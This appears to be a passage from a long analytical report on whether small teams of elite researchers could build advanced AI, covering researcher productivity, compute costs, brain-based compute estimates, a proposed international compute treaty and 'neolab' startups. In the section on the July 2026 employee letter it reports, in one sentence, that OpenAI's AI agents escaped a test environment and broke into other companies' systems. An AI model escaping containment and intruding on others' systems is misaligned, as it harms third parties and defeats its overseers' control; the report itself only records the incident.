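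Star researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that other companies haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Epoch AI points out that either could raise their pay even if they aren't much better at research, and that companies may misjudge how much quality matters. So a researcher paid a hundred times as much as another could be a hundred times better, or only 50% better.

### Whether numbers can replace taste

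Research taste is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying. Epoch AI's example makes it look irreplaceable only because it assumes that all the very good researchers find the same two insights in ten experiments, while the star finds three. Suppose instead that each very good researcher has an independent one-in-five chance of seeing the lesson in any given experiment. At least one of two such researchers would see it 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), so together they would average 3.6 insights from ten experiments, more than the star. Real researchers fall somewhere between these cases, since they read the same papers but don't all think alike.

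Extra people help much less when the hard part is choosing the experiments. If very good researchers choose experiments that succeed one time in five, ten experiments will produce about two successes whether the company employs ten such researchers or a thousand. Some top researchers also have a reputation for what the industry calls "yolo runs", in which they change many things at once on intuition. Most people would have to test each change separately. If that would take ten runs, a successful yolo run saves nine, but after a failed one it is hard to tell which change was at fault.

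By the same arithmetic, a small group would struggle to keep up. Suppose the star, whose choices succeed 30% of the time, leaves for a group that can run only one large experiment at a time. The group can expect 0.3 successes in the time that the company, without its star, gets two. Even if the group could run three experiments at a time, two out of every three would have to succeed for it to keep up. Good judgment about which experiments to run reduces waste but doesn't remove the need to run them, and a star is most valuable to an employer that can run many.

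This supports a rival view, that AI progress depends mostly on compute and researchers differ only modestly. Spending patterns fit this view. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalls committing $100 billion to $200 billion before he had seen the models the money was for. Even the lower figure is 500 times what Meta reportedly promised Pang. But companies would also spend this way if researchers were decisive and cost far less than compute. Meta's later success or failure can't show whether the new leaders or the added hardware mattered, because Meta was already rich in compute in 2025 and then replaced much of its AI leadership while buying much more hardware.

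Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need about one gaming graphics card. If so, a small group could test as many ideas as it could think of, but so could thousands of other people. An exceptional researcher would then keep an advantage only by having ideas that none of them would have.

### How unequal scientists are

Scientific output is uneven. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted publications in chemistry and physics and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². Under this rule, now called Lotka's law, about 608 of every 1,000 authors publish one paper, 152 publish two, and six publish exactly ten.

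In 1957 William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, suggested an explanation for the differences in output he found among staff at several research laboratories. He proposed that publishing a paper requires several abilities, such as finding a good problem, working on it effectively and knowing when to stop, and that these multiply. A scientist who is 50% better than another at each of eight such abilities would then produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. Epoch AI mentions the same possibility for AI researchers, whose work combines inventing algorithms, engineering and running large clusters of chips. If abilities do multiply, real gaps in productivity could be large even if nobody is extraordinary at any one thing. People with different strengths might also match an exceptional researcher by working together, which would help a small group that cannot afford to hire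 one.

Paper counts also exaggerate the differences because a scientist who does well early gets better students, more money and more credit for shared work, all of which lead to more papers. Luck also matters. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reported in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016) that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. They still found stable differences between scientists, but someone recruiting a dozen people to make a breakthrough could not count on their best work coming next.

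Measurements of AI researchers are scarcer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 61 human experts attempt research-engineering problems for its benchmark RE-Bench, usually for eight hours each. They made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. Results therefore varied considerably among people METR had selected for their expertise. But the tasks were small and self-contained, and each had a score to improve. Research taste matters most when nobody has defined the problem. Epoch AI says it knows of no good way to measure the quality of researchers.

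### What happens when a star disappears

A better test of someone's importance is what happens without them. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examines 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career. It reports that the stars' co-authors published 5 to 8% less afterwards, adjusted for quality, and never made up the loss. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay and other colleagues, examines whole fields. After a star died, their collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders moved in and wrote papers that were unusually likely to be highly cited. A living star may discourage rival approaches, so concentrating resources on a few people could leave good ideas untried.

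Stronger evidence that individuals matter comes from German universities, which lost many of their best scientists when the Nazi government dismissed them. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared these losses with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing fairly soon, but the loss of scientists affected them for decades. Losing stars did particular damage because stars attract other good scientists. Waldinger had found in an earlier study that the colleagues who stayed did not become noticeably less productive, so the departments seem to have suffered mainly because they hired weaker scientists afterwards.

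Something similar may happen in AI, though companies can hire faster than universities could. Several members of Pang's team of 50 to 60 followed him from Apple to Meta, and about a dozen important researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation in 2025. Apple promoted a successor from within the team and later hired a new head of AI from Microsoft. A group of twelve would find it much harder to survive losing several people at once. Thinking Machines, an AI startup founded by a former OpenAI executive, lost four co-founders within a year, according to 新智元. One of them, Lilian Weng, cited exhaustion when she resigned, and within two days she was reported to be leading research on self-improving AI at OpenAI.

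### What researchers could do with their power

If a project depends on a few people, they can stall it by refusing to work, or make their work conditional on safety measures. They can also take their know-how to a competitor or start their own company. Anthropic acknowledges some of this dependence in its share prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* mentions the risk of losing key staff, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds Amodei's reputation. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in these documents, so the entries do not show how serious the dependence is.

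The superstar effect suggests that one researcher has less power to stop AI work by refusing to do it than their salary implies. In Epoch AI's example, a company that loses its star still gets two insights out of three. It will pay a lot to keep the star because a rival might otherwise get ahead, but the work continues either way. A researcher who resigns over safety may even make things worse if a less careful person takes the job. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity", according to Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Anthropic filed to sell shares the following month.

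Researchers have much more power when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because Microsoft had plenty of compute and the board could not have replaced them all. But the employees used this power to defeat a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. Employees with enough power to make a company more careful can also make it less careful, especially when they own shares in it.

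### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools" that a deliberate, industry-wide slowdown would require. They neither called for an immediate slowdown nor threatened to stop work.

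akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives the total as 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of the signatories by company, with the number of staff taken from LinkedIn:

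| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn probably overstates headcounts, since Anthropic reported only 5,300 employees two months later. The true shares of employees who signed may therefore be somewhat higher. thezvi argues that who signed matters more than the overall shares, because a far larger share of the most prominent researchers signed. If a few individuals do control progress, their influence should have been visible here.

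OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost immediately. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Someone who privately favours slowing down gains little from saying so alone, but can act differently after learning that competitors agree. By 30 July, Altman had said that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

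It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the letter. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said this had forced the company to pause training. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, starting with independent evaluators inside each company. Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, identifies Amodei's main reasons as the speed at which AI was improving itself and the July break-in.

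The law firm warns that an agreement between competitors to slow down could break American antitrust law, so employees cannot solve the problem just by persuading their managers. The signatories did not get the government support they had asked for. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI* reports that by October President Trump had dismissed worries about AI as a hoax and praised companies for regulating themselves. The article places Zuckerberg among those arguing against regulation, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter.

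Anthropic, where support was strongest, did not agree to slow down by itself either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will admit outside evaluators but that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. The post also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee it. Its staff therefore have some formal power as well as the option of leaving, but if they used that power to slow their own company, its competitors could carry on.

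Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, complained that the letter was still "softpedaling". The mild wording probably helped to attract so many senior people. The letter also does not show what they could achieve by refusing to work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a more direct appeal from earlier in 2026, in which nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on the use of AI. A strike by the researchers who signed in July would properly test their power, but it would have to include several competing companies, and probably hundreds of people at each.

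## Whether the cost of computing keeps small groups out

Researchers who leave a frontier developer take their know-how but not the chips. If progress depends on compute, a small group of brilliant people will have plenty of ideas but no way to turn them into a highly capable system. A startup with $10 million for compute could pay for about a fiftieth of a current frontier training run. Anthropic spent $10 million on computing and infrastructure every five hours in the first half of 2026.

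The gap is as wide when measured in chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. At that speed, they would need 200 years for a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP, and finishing it in 100 days would take almost 12,000 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), frontier developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips.

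### Why experiments make the barrier higher

Copying other people's methods doesn't remove the need for experiments, which take up most of AI companies' compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI can learn a lot from what others publish, but Epoch AI finds that they too spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A company that knows a method worked for somebody else still has to work out how to make it work on its own data and chips.

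Small experiments can also mislead. Some methods, including the transformer, save more compute as training runs get larger. A group that tests ideas only on tiny models may reject a good idea, or keep one that stops helping at full size.

Suppose a group has $10 million and computing costs about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's figure. If the group spends everything on one training run, it gets 10^25 FLOP and a single attempt with untested methods. If it spends three-quarters of the money on experiments, it has 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP left for the final run, less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

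Being short of compute can help a company by giving it good reason to gamble on methods that would save a lot of compute. A large company may stick to proven recipes because a failed run costs it so much. But Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold compute gap, which is roughly what many Chinese companies face. Larger companies can hire at least as much talent, test more of its ideas, and copy from smaller companies, especially those that publish their models. Smaller companies do benefit more from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it, and it works only as long as the larger companies sell access to their best models.

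Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited and that a big algorithmic breakthrough could change whether the cost of computing keeps small groups out. Without one, the final training run alone would cost fifty times the budget of a group with $10 million.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

A small group that can wait can match this year's AI systems for less money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

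Part of the fall comes from chips, as the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The rest comes from algorithmic progress, and estimates of its speed vary widely. MIRI cited a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, but thought newer data showed a much faster trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of up to sixfold a year, and the highest recent estimates are 16- to 60-fold.

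These rates imply very different waiting times. If a capability costs $1 billion today, its price has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before a group with $1 million can afford it:

years to wait = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait if chip prices stay the same | Wait if operations per dollar double every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |
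| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

The table covers only the final training run. Its figures assume that progress continues at a steady rate and that the small group learns every new method as soon as the large companies do. The second assumption is generous, since OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If some improvements work best in enormous runs, a group with $1 million will also gain less from them than the average rate suggests.

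Some of the disagreement over rates probably comes from different views of what counts as the same capability. Epoch AI finds that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models cut the compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. Someone who measures progress on a test like MATH will therefore see prices fall very quickly, but a group that wants a system able to do most intellectual work will probably have to wait longer for it to become affordable.

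### The compute in a human lifetime

A new paradigm could make the wait irrelevant if it needed little compute from the start. The human brain gives a rough idea of how little might be enough. In a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world, the researcher Ajeya Cotra started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes:

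10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

Cotra called this the "lifetime anchor". She estimated that this much compute cost about $10 million in 2019, as Steven Byrnes recounts in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* started from a slightly lower figure, 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and estimated that it cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. At the 2025 price, $10 million would pay for fifty full-length attempts, so a startup could afford experiments as well as a final run.

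Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She multiplied the compute by about 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP, because today's models need far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime and human-made machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. At MIRI's price that would cost about $1 billion, which is again more than a small group could afford. She also pointed out that many companies could already have afforded the unadjusted amount of compute, and none had built a transformative system with it.

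Byrnes replies that nobody could have built it, because nobody knows the algorithm. He expects an algorithm like the brain's to learn from about as little data as the brain does. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. He estimates that chips performing 10^15 operations a second would already use about 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses 20 watts.

These replies work only if researchers discover an algorithm close to the brain's own. The commenter who estimated the cost of a lifetime run faced a different objection, that evolution shaped the newborn's brain using vastly more data than one person gets. If AI developers have to repeat part of that search, an estimate based on a single lifetime is far too low. The commenter replied that evolution is a very inefficient search, but agreed that both possibilities deserve some weight.

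Byrnes's own guess is lower still. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he counts about 10^14 connections between brain cells, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second. He allows one operation per signal, which gives at most 10^14 operations a second, close to the 8 × 10^13 or so that an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, performs. He thinks the true requirement could be a hundred times lower, because programmers could write the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating its cells. A laptop, for example, multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

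He gave a 75% chance that one such card would be enough to run a human-level AI a few years after people have learned how to build one. That estimate doesn't directly cover training, for which he again relies on the comparison with people. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain compute as one year of engineering work. For today's kind of AI, the writer Holden Karnofsky had suggested the ratio might be several hundred million.

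In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the new paradigm to need a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new paradigm would need about 2 × 10^22. One RTX 4090 would take more than seven years to do that at the speed Byrnes gives for it, though he imagines "many months" for a single card. He expects that researchers would in practice use about ten H100s, which is still cheap but more than a gaming computer.

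Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the card can hold, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training would take around 1,000 graphics cards, mainly because of memory. A funded startup could get those, but a hobbyist probably could not.

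If Byrnes is badly wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed some principle that makes the brain computationally efficient and used brute-force computing instead. Companies with large clusters would then reach human-level AI first, as Ryan Greenblatt expects. Byrnes answers that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones. A startup or university that found the algorithm might get it to human level on the chips it already had, without persuading anyone to pay for a data centre.

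### Whether danger depends on the gap

Cheaper training helps large companies too. Suppose the cost of training falls to a tenth of what it was. A group with $1 million can now train a model that used to cost $10 million, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $10 billion, which they call the performance effect. More groups can reach any given level of capability, but the company still has a thousand times as much effective compute as the small group.

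In practice the leaders have pulled further ahead by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and training GPT-4 three years later reportedly cost up to $100 million. The lead shrinks only when there is little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute now gives little advantage at that task.

The gap offers some protection because large companies will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, and can warn others before smaller groups reach it. They can also use their better models for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend close oversight of the largest developers, but warn that this addresses the most severe risks only "for a time".

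A lead in AI helps less where attack is easier than defence. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. Such models may also need little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP, around a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

Byrnes doubts that the people with the best AI would use it to protect everyone else. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many intelligent people and powerful institutions could try to ban it, but most are not trying, and some support it. If the same happens with AI, it matters little that a company has a system a thousand times better than the one a careless group is using to start a pandemic. He thinks a few AIs as inventive as a great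 scientist could probably start one.

Byrnes has the stronger case for pandemics, because a weaker AI that can design one virus is dangerous no matter what AI others have. For cyberattacks, the gap can matter a great deal if defenders use it in time. The table suggests how long they might have. After a company spends $1 billion to reach a dangerous capability, a group with $1 million can train something similar in about six years at the slowest rate and in less than two at the fastest. With a cheap new paradigm, defenders might get no warning at all. These waiting times apply only to groups that train their own model, not to those that steal or download one.

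### Limiting compute

Governments can count chips and inspect data centres, so compute is a natural thing to regulate as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The authors work for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and its main limits on compute would be:

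| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval in advance and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

People could keep using existing models, and negotiators could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers to look for hidden chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect any serious company but almost no one else.

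The ban starts well below the size of current frontier runs because, MIRI explains, nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. MIRI calls even these limits a gamble, since 10^24 FLOP might already be enough to build it.

Under these rules, a run at the lifetime estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would need approval, but 16 H100s could finish it in about 220 days. They could finish a run at Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days. The treaty would allow anyone to keep that many chips outside a monitored facility, so a group that ignored the approval rule would be caught only if it were unlucky or careless. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

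Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. The ban starts at 100 times the compute allowed without approval. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in a little over four years anyone could match today's largest legal run without approval. At 60-fold a year, this would take about 13 months. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower its compute limit as algorithms improve. But MIRI set the approval threshold at 10^22 partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not break the rules by accident, and a government that kept lowering it would eventually have to police them as well.

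### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the other rules harder to enforce. Inspectors would let monitored training runs use only algorithms that existed before the treaty, and would interview researchers to find out whether anyone was secretly developing new ones.

If such a ban succeeded, algorithmic progress would nearly stop, and only cheaper chips would reduce the cost of a given capability. Unlike limits on compute, a ban would also deprive small groups of published research to build on. The small group Byrnes describes would rely on other researchers' experiments with toy models, and without them it would have to do most of the work alone. A ban could have this effect even if some researchers evaded it, since most professional researchers depend on employers, grants and journals, all of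 which governments can regulate.

Byrnes fears the new paradigm as much as anyone, but he considers such a ban so unlikely that discussing it wastes time. Experiments with toy models look like ordinary science, and in his scenario the decisive algorithm is still obscure shortly before it becomes superintelligent. Regulators would have to recognise the dangerous papers before anyone had shown that they were dangerous. Many of the researchers doing this work describe it in safety terms, as making AI more "controllable" or "robust". Byrnes thinks most of them are sincere, which would make them more persuasive to a regulator. He also recalls that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm. By his account, the restrictions did not stop it from spreading, and the courts found them unconstitutional.

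That case points to an objection of principle to limiting research. Such a limit restricts what people may investigate and publish, and enforcing it would require officials to question scientists about their ideas, whereas a limit on large clusters restricts what a fairly small number of organisations can do with expensive equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course carries more. Their argument depends heavily on the size of the danger. They say that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify measures far stricter than those governments already apply to nuclear power. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could accept the rest of their reasoning and still reject the treaty.

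Enforcement has to become more intrusive as dangerous AI needs less compute. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that if a gaming card could run human-level AI, only extraordinary measures such as "totalitarian-level surveillance" would control it. Nvidia had reportedly already sold 130,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, mostly to individuals. Scher and colleagues see the spread of chips as a reason to agree on limits soon, while there are still relatively few places to inspect. They admit that the political will for this does not exist, as do Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) in the version published that July. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, it is already too late to limit it, because hundreds of thousands of people own enough of it.

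## What small AI companies have achieved so far

Since 2024, investors have given small teams of well-known researchers enough money to buy a lot of compute, hoping that one team will catch or overtake the frontier developers. This tests a less extreme idea than Byrnes's. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 of these neolabs founded in two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% (at most ten companies) had a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations.

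Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in several neolabs, counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion in funding over three years. The two counts cover different periods and probably different kinds of company, since Radical Ventures attributes only $15 billion to neolabs pursuing general intelligence.

The table describes seven neolabs as of late 2026. Many of the figures come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a comparison by the forecasting company FutureSearch. A dash marks a missing or unreliable figure.

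| Company and best-known founder | Staff | Money raised | Compute | Stated aim | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | About 50 | About $8 billion | Due to grow tenfold by mid-2027 | Safe superintelligence as its only product | None |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | 43 | $1.2 billion | Google is its cloud partner | Automating research, starting with machine learning | None, though a few companies have seen early results |
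| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | – | $1.1 billion | A large Nvidia cluster on Google Cloud | AI that learns from experience instead of human data | – |
| Recursive Superintelligence (Richard Socher) | – | Hundreds of millions of dollars | – | AI that improves itself | – |
| Flapping Airplanes (Ben Spector) | – | $180 million | – | Learning from far less data | – |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | – | Over $2 billion | At least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, starting in early 2027 | AI that customers can adapt | Tinker (a tool for adapting models) and Inkling (a model) |
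| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | About 230 | About $4.6 billion | Rented for $150 million a month | Open-weight frontier models | Beam 1.0 (a model) |

These companies have few people but a great deal of money. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, or $160 million per employee. Discovery Loop has raised about $28 million per employee and Reflection AI about $20 million. If one of them succeeds, it will show that a few dozen people can be enough when they have billions of dollars, but it will be much weaker evidence about what a startup with $10 million could do.

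Funders of neolabs cite the earlier successes of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began as small groups. Radical Ventures calculates that together they raised only $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the launch of ChatGPT. Safe Superintelligence alone has since raised more than that. But the frontier developers now have nearly $400 billion in cumulative funding, so the same money buys a much smaller share of the field's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew to thousands of employees, so they are good evidence that a small group can become a frontier developer but weaker evidence that it can stay small.

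### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper with two others and was later OpenAI's chief scientist. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, promising "one goal and one product". They planned to release nothing before that product, so that commercial deadlines would not distract the researchers. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* puts the staff at roughly 50, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. FutureSearch could publicly verify only two of them as former senior staff of the three leading developers. SSI therefore has one very famous researcher, but not a whole team of the people Meta was bidding for in 2025.

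Sutskever explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which companies improved a known recipe by making everything larger, and thought the field was returning to an age of research. In his view, today's models learn much less flexibly than people do, and more compute alone will not fix this. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away, close to Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25.

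He also argued that testing an idea takes far less compute than exploiting it. Researchers built AlexNet on two graphics cards and the transformer on no more than 64. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and he said the gap in research compute between it and the large companies was smaller than the totals suggested, because the large companies spend so much on serving customers and on separate product teams.

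This correction is fair but probably not large enough. If only a third of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to research, Anthropic still spent about as much on research in those six months as SSI had raised in its first two years. SSI might still use its compute better by concentrating on one idea, because a large company that pursues twenty approaches may give each of them less compute than SSI gives its favourite.

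In July 2025, after Gross had left and rumours had spread that other companies wanted to buy SSI, Sutskever told staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do" (SSI, *Updates*, 2025). On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to its new Vera Rubin chips, and quoted Sutskever as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) cites a post in which SSI said that it would increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Levy added that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer".

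Neither Nvidia nor SSI disclosed the size of the investment. The $5 billion figure in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) came from one person briefed on the deal, and Bloomberg had already reported the same amount. Reported totals for SSI's funding vary. The Economist gives $8 billion, which matches the sum of this $5 billion, the $1 billion SSI raised in 2024 and the $2 billion it raised in 2025. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) gives $7 billion. FutureSearch found company profiles with totals from $3 billion to $14.1 billion, and it calls the highest figure fabricated.

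If the reports are right, $5 billion would pay for the compute for about ten training runs at the current frontier price of $500 million each. It would also cover Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for about 100 days. So the deal lets SSI attempt a very large run, but not match a frontier developer's spending for long.

Nvidia's investment is some evidence that SSI has found something promising. Nvidia says it had "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, and its engineers can judge the work better than most investors can. But Globes expects SSI to return the money by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia also invests in more AI model companies than any other strategic investor, according to Radical Ventures, including Thinking Machines, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence. Because it backs so many competing approaches, its investment in SSI may not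 mean it considers SSI's the best.

The phrase "worthy of scaling up" suggests that an idea worked in small experiments. SSI can find out whether it still helps at full size only by doing the large run. Its founders have a use for ten times more compute, so they evidently don't expect to build superintelligence on a few gaming cards. Their plan fits the claim that a small group could discover the missing idea, but it fits the claim that a small group could build highly capable AI only if that group can raise billions of dollars.

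In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, predicted that it would launch a model within days. Globes also reported speculation that the model could update its own weights while reading a document, which today's language models do not do. By 14 November, 29 months after its founding, SSI had published no model, product, paper or demonstration, and FutureSearch (2026) gave a 5% chance that it would publish any of these before the end of the year.

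Outsiders can infer very little about SSI's progress from this silence. The company promised at the start to release nothing, so they would see the same thing whether the research was going well or badly. Sutskever has since softened the plan, saying that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve some gradual release, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Until SSI releases something, its example shows that a few dozen people can raise the money to try, but it doesn't support any of the three claims about small groups.

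### Companies betting on another method

Flapping Airplanes comes closest to Byrnes's picture because it hopes to need far fewer resources of every kind. Ben Spector, his brother Asher and Aidan Smith launched it in January 2026 with $180 million from investors including Google's venture fund and Sequoia. They observe that a person learns from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model is trained on, and want to find training methods that close this gap. The brain shows that such learning is possible, though the company does not intend to copy it closely.

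A method that learned from a thousandth of the data would normally need far less compute too, since training compute grows with the amount of data processed. But a program that went over a small dataset many times, or did much more work on each example, could need less data without needing less compute. A company might therefore build a very data-efficient learner that still needed a data centre. If Flapping Airplanes reduced both, that would strongly support the finding claim and, in turn, the building claim, because other small groups could also afford to use the method.

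David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025. He compares human data to a fossil fuel, and wants AI to learn from its own experience by trial and error. AlphaZero did this in board games, where it could play millions of games and every game had a clear result. Most intellectual work can't be scored as quickly or as reliably, so Silver's company needs good simulated worlds or some other source of feedback, either of which may require a lot of compute. The company raised $1.1 billion in the largest first funding round in Europe's history, with the British government's Sovereign AI fund among the investors.

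FutureSearch forecasts when each of six neolabs will first have a model that ranks among the world's top five or that independent experts judge to be in that class. Its median dates are April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection AI, January 2032 for Thinking Machines, October 2036 for Ineffable Intelligence and January 2038 for Discovery Loop. The latest median is June 2039, for AMI Labs, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun founded to build models of the physical world. The ranges are very wide, with SSI's 80% interval running from November 2027 to July 2039.

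FutureSearch concludes that investing in neolabs is a bet against superintelligence. If AI soon takes over AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, those companies will extend their lead long before a neolab has anything competitive. On this view, investing in neolabs makes sense only if language models stop improving and neolabs have ten years or more to try something else.

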